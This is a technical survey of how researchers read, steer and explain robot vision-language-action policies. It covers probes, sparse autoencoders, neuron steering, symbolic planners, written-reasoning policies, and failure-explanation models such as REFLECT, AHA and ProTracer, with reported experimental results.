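The simplest edit removes a direction. A researcher takes a linear probe's row of weights w for one fact and subtracts from the activations h the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), then w · h is 7 and w · w is 2, so h′ is (−0.5, 0.5). The edit makes the probe's weighted sum zero for any h. Other directions may carry the same fact, so researchers train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat the process until no linear probe beats chance. They then run the policy's remaining layers on the edited activations. If the robot behaves as before, the policy may not use the fact, or it may use a copy that no linear probe can read.

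Activation injection replaces activations instead of deleting part of them. A researcher runs the policy with the bowl on the left and records one layer's activations at every step. The researcher then runs it with the bowl on the right, overwriting that layer's activations with the recorded ones at each step. If the arm reaches left, the injected activations were enough to determine its direction. But they also contain the arm's position, the planned movement and much else, so the result does not show that the encoded bowl position caused the reach.

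In training data, an object nearly always appears in its usual location, so a feature that sends the arm to the bowl may represent either the bowl or the place where it usually sits. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* argues that injecting a recording into a scene with a different layout can distinguish the two, while steering a single feature cannot.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations:

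h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. The direction can come from a probe's weights, from a single neuron or from a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It addresses a problem called superposition: a policy represents more things than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions u₁, u₂, … and rebuilds each set of activations as a weighted sum:

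x ≈ b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Here b is a constant, and each weight aᵢ measures how active feature i is. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. Depending on the design, it also either penalises the sum of the weights or allows only a fixed number of them to be above zero. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with six invented features. As the arm descends towards a black bowl, their values are (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5). The active features mean "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The features for "gripper near the bowl", "bowl grasped" and "bowl lifted" are at zero. Together, the six values suggest that the policy is about to close the gripper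 too early. An operator could understand that at once if the real features were this clear.

### Neurons for "slow" and "up"

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered VLAs through single neurons without extra training data. In part of each layer, every neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by how active the neuron is and adds the result to the layer's output. These lists have the same format as the model's final output, which the model converts into a score for every item in its vocabulary. Häon and colleagues applied that conversion to each neuron's list to see which items scored highest. For one neuron in OpenVLA, the top five were all versions of "up".

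Such words come from the vision-language model that a VLA is built on, and robot training did not erase them. In random samples from π0 and from its original vision-language model, similar shares of neurons favoured words with a recognisable pattern. Häon and colleagues then selected groups of neurons by their words and held the neurons' activity at a fixed value, whatever the camera showed.

In simulation, they tested groups of "fast" and "slow" neurons in OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts per task in each setting. The gripper's displacement was 28% larger on average with the fast neurons than with the slow ones, and 149% larger in the most extreme setting. The standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison showed almost no effect. Because these figures compare the fast neurons with the slow ones, they cannot show whether either group changed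 the robot's ordinary speed.

They also steered "up" neurons. The average displacement was 0.098 when they drew the neurons from all layers, 0.086 from the later half and 0.007 from the earlier half. But they measured displacement along the y-axis, and Buurmeijer and colleagues use z for vertical movement in LIBERO. Steering the neurons clearly affected the movement, but it is hard to tell whether the arm went up.

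The physical tests used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as vocabulary items, on a UR5 arm. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned it on their own demonstrations. In 75 of these, a person moved a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height. The instruction was always the same, so these demonstrations showed different heights without naming them. The researchers then amplified six neurons associated with "low" or six associated with "high", and ran ten rollouts for each condition.

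The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while six random neurons made little difference. This is fairly good evidence that the neurons' meaning mattered, because a general disturbance would have affected the path in both cases. But the "high" neurons, like the random ones, left the robot close to its normal behaviour. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal path as high.

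Similarly, in the speed test, "slow" neurons reduced movement and "fast" ones hardly changed it. However, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, and the researchers compared the movements that the steered models would have made. Three of the six "slow" neurons were more strongly associated with the word "safe", so the label "slow" did not fully describe the intervention. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". An operator would want to know which was happening.

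### Setting a probe's reading to a chosen value

Buurmeijer and colleagues connect reading and steering more closely. They train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to read a feature such as the gripper's height, and then use the same weights to change that feature.

Their controller makes the smallest edit that moves the reading into a target range. If the reading r is below the minimum m, it adds

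u = (m − r) w / (w · w)

to the activations. Suppose w is (3, 4), the reading is 0.10 m and the minimum is 0.20 m. Then w · w is 25 and u is (0.012, 0.016), which raises the reading by exactly 0.10. If the reading is already in range, the controller does nothing. It adds only about 1% to the computing time.

They tested this on π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm. The table shows how often the robot behaved as the researchers wanted, with 100 rollouts per method for the bottle and 50 for each of the other tasks. The last column shows their results for Häon and colleagues' neuron method.

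| Desired behaviour | Unedited policy | Reworded instruction | Controller | Word-labelled neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 73% | 3% |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% | 38% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% | 64% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% | 94% |

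The controller moved behaviour in the predicted direction every time, so these probe directions meet the causal standard much better than Lu and colleagues' untested ones. The neurons were less reliable, and in the bottle task they made the preferred grasp less common, so the words most strongly associated with a neuron can be a misleading guide to its effect.

The mug task also shows that a probe's reading can fail to match the robot's behaviour. The controller is designed to force the reading into the target range, but in 13 of 50 rollouts the robot still grasped the rim, putting a gripper finger in the coffee. A screen showing the edited reading would presumably have indicated a handle grasp in those rollouts. Even if a feature influences behaviour on average, its reading may therefore be unreliable in a single attempt.

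A robot can also be controlled well without any internal explanation. When Buurmeijer and colleagues limited how high a robot lifted objects in simulation, clipping its output movements also worked well.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Probes and word searches can find only what researchers look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders to find features first and then interpreted them. They examined 120 random features from π0.5 and OpenVLA by hand and judged 95 interpretable, meaning that each became active at a recognisable event or scene.

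A feature could be interpretable without being general, however. Swann and colleagues trained a classifier on 30 hand-labelled features to separate general features, which respond to events across many episodes, from those tied to a few memorised episodes. In one layer of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, it classified 32 of 2,044 features as general. The share was about 11% across four layers of a version trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot data, and below 0.5% in OpenVLA. The researchers think the classifier undercounts general features. For example, it rejected a feature that was active in 73% of episodes because the feature activated only once in each, when the arm was in its starting position.

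Swann and colleagues then steered two general features in π0.5, each in three simulated tasks. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When they amplified it, the robot moved above the object and hovered without picking it up. The other is normally active while the robot carries an object. When they amplified it, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. Both results closely match the features' meanings, and a general loss of control would be unlikely to produce such orderly mistakes. But they also report that many features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects when steered.

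Ahmed and colleagues dispute how much of a VLA is memorised. They note that Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all image patches and words before training the autoencoder, and had a person name the features from the episodes where they were active. Ahmed and colleagues kept the patches and words separate, fixed a list of possible names beforehand, and accepted a name only if it was at least 90% precise on new episodes. In OpenVLA, many names held up on a task that their system had never seen. The estimated share of memorised features therefore depends heavily on how researchers build the autoencoder and name its features.

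They also fixed named features at high values while the simulated robot ran. In OpenVLA, 12 of 14 motion features worked as named. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions barely moved the arm. In π0.5, the features moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Amplifying the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts, and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The feature does affect the arm's movement, but anyone who predicted that movement from the feature's name would have been wrong.

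In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ranked features by how sharply their activity changes around events such as a grasp or a release. Their system identifies these events by finding points where the gripper's path changes and grouping similar ones. They then set one feature at a time to zero and measured how often the policy completed its LIBERO tasks.

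| Part of the policy | No edit | Event-ranked feature at zero | Random feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the event ranking identified features that matter for success, since removing features chosen for high average activity instead lowered success by less than 5 points. In the action expert, removing highly active features did as much damage as removing event-ranked ones, so the collapse in success is weak evidence about the role of events. The small effect of removing backbone features doesn't prove that they are unimportant, since several may carry the same information and make up for the loss of one.

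Success rates can also miss changes in how a robot moves, and Jin and colleagues measured how high the robot lifted the bowl too. Increasing one feature in the action expert by half raised the lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and another feature raised it by 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. The first feature came from the random comparison group, so the ranking misses some features with useful effects. On a real arm, suppressing features in one layer moved the gripper farther from the coloured chips named in the instruction, but did not reliably control which colour the arm approached.

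Jin and colleagues also replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and changed nothing else. At layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. Small errors can push OpenVLA's output into the wrong action bins, and the robot often stalled. A list of features can therefore look almost complete while leaving out something the policy needs. Their later edits avoided this problem by changing only the chosen feature's contribution and keeping the rest of the original activations.

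### Does steering explain an unsteered robot?

A steered network may enter states that it would never reach on its own, and its behaviour there may reveal little about normal operation. Jin and colleagues found that strong edits could make a simulated arm unstable, and they limited edit strength on their real robot for safety. Random edits of equal size help rule out general damage, but a strong edit along a meaningful direction could still produce movement through a mechanism that the policy rarely uses.

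Smaller edits, like those of Buurmeijer and colleagues, are a better answer, and so is steering towards states the policy has already visited. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* shifts activations towards those recorded in successful rollouts, and reports average gains of about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. Arbitrary, unnatural states would be unlikely to improve a robot's performance that much. But COAST shifts a whole region of activations at once, so it doesn't show that any one fact, such as grasped(bowl), caused the improvement.

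Explaining a particular failure is harder. Suppose a robot hovers over a bowl and a monitor shows that Swann and colleagues' pre-grasp feature is active. Their experiment showed that the feature can cause hovering, but it is also active before ordinary grasps. It might be active now only because the gripper is above a bowl, while something else prevents the grasp. To find out, a researcher would have to replay the failed attempt, turn the feature down and see whether the robot picked up the bowl. That is possible in a simulator, which can restore the exact moment of failure, but usually not on a physical robot, and an operator has no time to try.

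Defenders of causal testing can reply that developers can do the testing in advance. Once they know what a feature usually does, an operator can treat its activity as a clue, much as a mechanic knows what a worn brake does without testing it on every car. That seems reasonable, but the clue doesn't establish why a particular attempt failed. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model use their named features, including the motion features they had tested by steering, to write notes on failures. The notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts. They attribute this to their list of concepts, which covered too few stages of the task.

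Causal features may also have no name that an operator would recognise. *RAVEL* (2024), which compares interpretability methods on language models, notes that sparse autoencoders do not produce features with obvious meanings. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may not match a single human concept. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that even when an autoencoder reconstructs its input accurately, a second one may not learn the same features. The evidence from robots is somewhat better. Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders from different random starts, and the two shared 81–83% of their named features.

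Ahmed and colleagues fix the list of names beforehand, which keeps the display readable. But their monitor leaves out every feature that matches no name, including any that might have caused the failure. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that would not need a name for each feature, though it is only a proposal. It would warn people when the policy relies on memorised features instead of general ones, and an operator could respond by watching the robot more closely or taking over.

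## The case for policies that follow or state an explicit plan

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders are attempts to recover an explanation from a policy built without one. Some researchers would rather build the explanation in, so that the robot either follows a plan people can read or writes down what it is about to do before it moves.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for this approach comes from outside robotics. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly, instead of a black box and a second model that explains it. A black box is a model too complicated for anyone to follow or one that its owner keeps secret.

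Rudin holds that explanations of black boxes must be partly wrong. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't be sure when. Even an explanation that predicts the black box's outputs well may rely on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for a person's risk of being arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so their model could have fitted the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

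She also points out that anyone who uses an explanation to troubleshoot a black box must check two models, the black box and the one that explains it. Lu and colleagues' panel has this problem because a wrong atom may come from either OpenVLA or the probe.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies less directly to probes. The explanations she criticises imitate a black box's outputs, whereas a probe reads one fact from the activations. It could be right about that fact without reproducing the whole policy. The COMPAS example applies more directly, because a probe can also find information that the policy doesn't use.

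Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. For instance, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But a robot's camera images are not data of this kind, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She also accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computation to build. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists interpretable reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, among ten open technical challenges. Rudin proposes forbidding a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so her argument applies to robotics only where someone can build an interpretable policy that works about as well as a VLA.

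### A planner that selects learned skills

In one candidate system, a symbolic planner works out the steps and small neural networks carry them out. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that learns both parts from as few as five demonstrations of a skill.

A person labels each demonstrated skill and compares snapshots to mark which demonstrations start or end in the same situation. The system turns this into a graph, with situations as points and skills as arrows between them. A solver then searches for the simplest set of facts and rules that produces the same graph. It returns a set of operators, each with preconditions (facts that must be true before it can run) and effects (facts that it changes).

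Suppose block 1 is on top of block 2 and the user wants it on platform 3. In plain words, the operator might be:

- **Action:** move block 1 from block 2 to platform 3
- **Preconditions:** nothing is on block 1, and platform 3 is free
- **Effects:** block 1 is on platform 3, and nothing is on block 2

The planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the current situation to the goal. Here one operator is enough, and the system divides it into four steps: reach the block, grasp it, reach the platform and release the block. Each step has its own learned test for when the step is finished and its own diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers into a movement over several passes.

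An operator who could see the plan would find answers to some questions but not others:

| Question | Answer from the plan |
|---|---|
| Why is the arm moving towards block 1? | The current step is to reach block 1, which has to go to platform 3. |
| Why doesn't the robot move block 2 first? | Block 1 is on top of it, so a precondition is false. |
| What will the robot do next? | Close the gripper on block 1. |
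| Why did the gripper close 2 cm to the left of block 1? | The plan contains no answer. |

The first three answers are faithful by construction because the system runs a skill only when the plan calls for it, so nobody has to edit activations to check them. Robots programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions can answer similar questions.

The plan also limits what could have caused a movement. Before a skill runs, a filter removes every object that the planning operator does not involve and gives the remaining positions relative to the gripper. A cup elsewhere on the table therefore can't influence the skill directly. If the gripper closes beside the block, a technician can compare the position that the skill received with the block's true position. If the two differ, the error probably came from the object detector. Otherwise, it probably came from the skill. A position decoded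 from OpenVLA-OFT does not allow this inference, because the policy may not have used that position.

The plan does not explain what happens inside a skill, whose activations are as unlabelled as a VLA's. This is a serious limit, because Lorang and colleagues report that their system failed only when a skill did not have its expected effect, never because of an error in reasoning. An operator can use the plan to see which step failed, but not why.

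The plan can also be wrong about the scene. The system runs each step until the learned test reports that it is finished, then starts the next. If the test wrongly reports a successful grasp, the arm moves to platform 3 with an empty gripper. The plan still correctly explains why the arm is moving there, but it wrongly records that the robot is holding block 1.

These systems are also less general than VLAs. Thierauf and Scheutz acknowledge in *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations* that symbolic systems need a predetermined set of facts and struggle with novelty. Lorang and colleagues avoid writing those facts by hand, but a person still has to label skills and match images. When the robot needs a new kind of action, such as screwing, the person has to do more of both. Their solver also works from the graph alone, so someone would presumably have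 to give its facts readable names before an operator could use them.

### The Towers of Hanoi comparison

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), from the Tufts University laboratory that probed OpenVLA, compares a planner-plus-skills system with a VLA. The task is Towers of Hanoi, in which a simulated arm must move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one without ever placing a larger block on a smaller one.

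They fine-tuned two versions of π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. One version received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received each step of a perfect plan as a separate instruction. The planner-plus-skills system learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. It used the same two camera views, with a separately trained detector to locate the blocks.

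| Test | π0, one instruction | π0, instructed step by step | Planner plus skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three-block game | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Four-block game (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Training time | about 40 hours | about 40 hours | 34 minutes |

Training π0 also took roughly 80 times as much energy.

The results for a single move suggest that much of the three-block gap had little to do with planning. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each succeeds independently 87% of the time, the robot finishes 0.87⁷, or 38%, of games, which is close to π0's 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the planner-plus-skills system, which finished 95%. The failures were not independent, since many of π0's games ended early, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute them mainly to poor movements rather than to choosing the wrong order. In Tufts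 University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, however, Scheutz, one of the researchers, attributes the planner-based system's advantage to rules that limit trial and error.

Planning mattered more in the four-block game, where the correct first move is to the middle platform. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the three-block path and carry the block to the right platform. The version with step-by-step instructions did this even though its instruction named the middle platform, so an operator reading the plan would have been wrong about where the arm was going. A plan therefore determines which skill runs only when the skills depend on it. When a VLA carries out the steps, the plan determines the instruction, but the VLA may not follow it.

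The task clearly favours the planner because the rules are exact, there are only a few known objects, and one bad move can ruin a long game. The comparison did not include unfamiliar objects or freely worded requests, which are the main reasons to use a VLA. But π0 had six times as many demonstrations and had seen complete three-block games, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain its low score on those games.

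Newer hybrids keep the VLA and add a plan. *NS-VLA* (2026) turns an instruction into an ordered list of basic actions, such as pick, place and close, and passes them to the VLA one at a time. It moves to the next action only when a neural classifier and a symbolic check on the gripper agree, which should make it harder for the plan to advance before the robot has finished the current action. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs of permitted steps to guide a VLA through clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. These designs keep more of the VLA's flexibility, but researchers still have to test whether the VLA follows each step.

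### Policies that write before they move

A VLA can also produce its own explanation. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenVLA to write out its reasoning before each action. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current sub-task and gives a short movement such as "move left". It then gives the gripper's position in the image and a box around each object.

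The demonstrations contained no record of what the people steering the robot were thinking, so Zawalski and colleagues generated the training text with other models. They used object detectors to produce the bounding boxes and derived the movement phrases from the robot's recorded motion. Google's Gemini model then wrote plans and sub-tasks to fit what the robot had done. The policy therefore learned to write plausible accounts of recorded movements.

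The text raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one, compared with OpenVLA trained on the same robot data. It also made some failures easier to understand. In one attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the text labelled a hammer as the screwdriver and the robot reached for the hammer. In human-error terms, this was a mistake, and an operator reading the text could have seen both the error and how to correct it.

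Zawalski and colleagues tested such corrections on three difficult kinds of task. A person could interrupt each attempt once with a comment such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT added the comment to the policy's reasoning, and the policy used the revised text for the next five steps. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. Two VLAs without written reasoning improved less when ChatGPT added the same kind of feedback to their instructions. Lu and colleagues have no comparable evidence that their panel helps operators. Still, Zawalski and colleagues warn that reading the text is not a "bullet-proof" way to interpret failures, because the policy could write one plan and carry out another.

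*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) generates much less text. Its model, with 55 billion parameters, first predicts a short motion phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the movement from the phrase, the image and the task. The researchers derived the phrases automatically from the directions in which the robot had moved most, which gave more than 2,500 combinations.

To correct RT-H, the user presses a key and types a new phrase or chooses a common one with a hotkey. If the gripper is about to close to the right of a bowl, the user can enter "move arm left". The new phrase replaces the predicted one, and the model computes the exact movement from the image. At regular intervals, the user can keep the phrase, change it or return control to the model.

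On eight difficult kitchen tasks, RT-2, a similar model without motion phrases, succeeded in 25% of attempts. RT-H did 15 percentage points better on its own and came close to 100% with live corrections. Retraining on 30 corrected attempts per task also improved RT-H. Retraining RT-2 on the same number of remote-control corrections reduced its success rate to 13%.

A motion phrase describes what the arm is about to do but gives almost no information about why. "Move arm left" could come from a policy that has located the bowl or from one that has memorised a path. However, an operator correcting a slip may not need the reason, since seeing which way the gripper has to move is enough.

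Writing out a plan slows a policy down. Zawalski and colleagues' version of OpenVLA produces about 350 tokens per step instead of seven. Reusing parts of the text for five steps made the policy 24% faster. Making two predictions would double RT-H's computing time, so Belkhale and colleagues predict the next phrase while computing the current movement, which removes nearly all of the delay.

### Does the written text drive the action?

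A policy that writes before acting works in two stages:

p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o)

Here o is what the policy receives (the image and instruction), z is the text and a is the action. The last term contains o as well as z, so the policy can ignore the text and act on the image alone. Foutter and colleagues define a stricter standard, under which the image can affect the action only through the text:

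p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z)

A robot arm could hardly meet this standard, because a sentence can't specify a grasp to the millimetre. A more realistic requirement is that changing the object or direction in the text should change the movement to match.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this with DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before every ten actions. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which share a scene, so the starting image does not show the policy which task to do. They replaced every object name with another, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this edit in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 simulated attempts per condition.

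| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the policy from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

Inserting the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped in all ten tasks, so the text clearly influences what the robot does. Its influence is only partial, though, since success remained 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. Some of the improvement may have come from removing the wrong names rather than supplying the right ones. Running the policy with no reasoning text would separate these effects.

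The second row of the table is the most worrying for an operator. In about three-quarters of those attempts, the robot completed the correct task while its reasoning named the wrong objects. An operator reading that text would have had good reason to stop a robot that was about to succeed. The researchers inserted the errors, so the result does not show how often a policy writes such misleading text by itself.

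The text mattered even less when the scene revealed more of the task. In an earlier run, swapping names in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 6.2 on the bowl-and-plate tasks of LIBERO-Spatial. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises this research as finding that DeepThinkVLA's actions are sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. An operator watching a LIBERO-Spatial task, which has two identical bowls, might therefore read "the bowl next to the ramekin" while the arm goes to the other bowl.

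Policies also differ in how closely they follow their reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which GraspVLA received reasoning that did not match its instruction. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. Text that controls a robot this strongly would be a good explanation of its behavior and an effective way to correct it, but anyone able to tamper with the text could also redirect the robot.

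In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on examples with and without reasoning, then had it act without writing any. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, about as often as a policy that wrote its reasoning every time. They conclude that learning to write reasoning improves the network's internal representations, so much of the benefit remains without the text. On a real robot, full written reasoning still worked best, but it limited the policy to about one action per second, compared with at least 3.5 per second without it.

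This gives developers a reason to drop the text after training. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that can shorten its reasoning, update it only occasionally or omit it, which makes the robot faster but deprives the operator of the explanation.

Correct text can also accompany the wrong action. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their policy's written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. For example, the written plan might be to pick up the soup, but the robot grasps the cream cheese. To fix this, they generate several possible movements, simulate the results and have a vision-language model choose the one that best matches the text. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. The method makes the text a better guide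 to what the robot will do, but it needs an accurate simulation, which is much harder to provide for a physical robot.

Another remedy is to train policies to keep their reasoning and actions consistent. Foutter and colleagues first examined 200 driving examples and found that training could improve a car's planned path even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model to check whether the scene description matches the image, whether each reasoning step follows from the one before, and whether the action matches the stated reason. Using this model's scores as a reward made the driving policy 1.6 times as responsive to edited scenes as a leading existing policy. But they note that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a policy could write consistent reasoning and still compute its action without using the text.

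## The case for explaining failures from video and robot logs

An operator can see explicit plans and written reasoning only if the developers built them into the robot's control system. Without them, a separate model can still compare the camera feeds and the robot's logs with the instruction and describe what went wrong. This works even if the policy's owner keeps the network secret, and unlike a probe, it doesn't break when the policy is retrained.

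Much of what an operator wants to know after a failure is also visible in the room. A good recording may be enough to show that the robot dropped the bowl or that the drawer was shut.

### REFLECT: turning recordings into text

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts a robot's recordings into text and asks GPT-4, a language model, to explain the failure. An object detector finds the objects in each image, and a depth camera supplies their positions. Fixed rules then turn the positions into relations. For example, a pot is "on top of" a burner if the two are less than 5 cm apart, over 70% of the pot's points lie within the burner's outline, and over 70% lie above the burner's top. Other networks label sounds and each object's state, such as "turned on". The result resembles Lu and colleagues' list of atoms, but it comes from cameras and microphones.

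REFLECT keeps the record short by saving only the moments when a relation changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal. GPT-4 checks the state at the end of each subgoal to determine whether the robot achieved it. When it first finds that the robot did not achieve a subgoal, it receives the history up to that point and explains the failure. If the robot achieved every subgoal but still failed the task, GPT-4 looks for an error in the plan.

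In one simulated example, a robot has to boil water. It fills a pot and heads for the stove, but at 36 seconds the record shows an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping. The robot continues, and at 44 seconds it tries to put down the pot it is no longer holding. GPT-4 identifies the failed subgoal and traces it to the drop eight seconds earlier.

Liu and his co-workers tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones. When the robot failed to carry out a step, human evaluators judged 88.4% of the explanations correct and informative in simulation and 68.8% in the real kitchen. The simulator supplied perfect object detection, whereas the real system made perception errors. When REFLECT had no audio input, the real-world figure fell to 50.0%.

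REFLECT's explanations also helped with repairs. A language-model planner corrected 79.1% of the simulated execution failures when it received them, compared with 41.9% without them. Earlier studies had found that explanations also helped non-experts assist robots. But Liu and colleagues note that REFLECT is weaker on low-level control failures. REFLECT describes relations between objects in text, so a gripper that closes 2 cm beside a bowl might appear only as an empty gripper.

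None of these failures came from a learned policy. The researchers inserted errors in the simulator, and a person steered the real arm. The tests therefore show that a model can identify a physical cause of failure, such as a dropped pot, but they don't show that it can identify why a policy acted as it did.

### AHA: training on manufactured failures

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to explain failures directly. Recordings of failures with written explanations are scarce, so the researchers wrote a program to make them. It takes a successful simulated demonstration and changes one part of it. It might leave the gripper open, loosen its grip, shift or rotate it, reorder the steps, or send it to the wrong object. After the simulator confirms that the task now fails, the program writes an explanation based on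 the change it made.

This produced 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks. Each image is a grid with a row for each camera and a column for each key moment. The table compares the 13-billion-parameter version of AHA with GPT-4o, a general model that received five examples. The explanation score is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the answer matches the reference explanation.

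| Test | AHA: correct verdict | GPT-4o: correct verdict | AHA: explanation | GPT-4o: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same simulator | 70.2% | 61.1% | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| Different simulator | 100% | 97.1% | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Real robot failures from REFLECT | 64.3% | 57.1% | 0.465 | 0.418 |

AHA detected failures better than GPT-4o, but its explanations scored about the same in both simulators and only slightly higher on the real robot. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

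AHA's training explanations also describe movements. "The gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle" is a complete explanation when the gripper was programmed to rotate that way. If a learned policy makes the same movement, the sentence is still true but doesn't explain why the policy made it.

### Detection is easier than diagnosis

Newer systems need less hand-labelled data. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a model trained on many recordings labelled only "success" or "failure" and a smaller number with written reasons. ARMOR gives a verdict and an explanation, then revises both over several rounds. In one simulated test, its verdict was correct on 91.7% of recordings and its explanation score was 0.718. On recordings from real warehouses, the figures were 73.3% and 0.503. Qi and colleagues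 warn against relying too heavily on such models where safety matters.

*ProTracer* uses the robot's logs to choose which video frames to examine, looking for moments when the gripper starts or stops closing or the arm starts or stops moving. It describes the log readings in sentences and gives them, with the matching frames, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one recording, the gripper opens too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. ProTracer located the start of a failure to within half a second in 71.2% of cases with the logs and 30.8% without them. With the logs but no images, it identified the type of failure only 15.0% of the time.

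| ProTracer's output | Short recordings (average 12 s) | Long recordings (average 54 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the attempt failed | 99.3% correct | 87.0% correct |
| Type of failure | 72.9% correct | 57.9% correct |
| Reason for the failure | 69.4 out of 100 | 49.2 out of 100 |
| How to avoid it | 50.9 out of 100 | 40.1 out of 100 |

ProTracer does worst on the later rows, which an operator who can already see that the bowl is on the floor needs more than the first. ProTracer also needs the complete recording and takes 40 to 60 seconds to analyse it, so it cannot help during the attempt.

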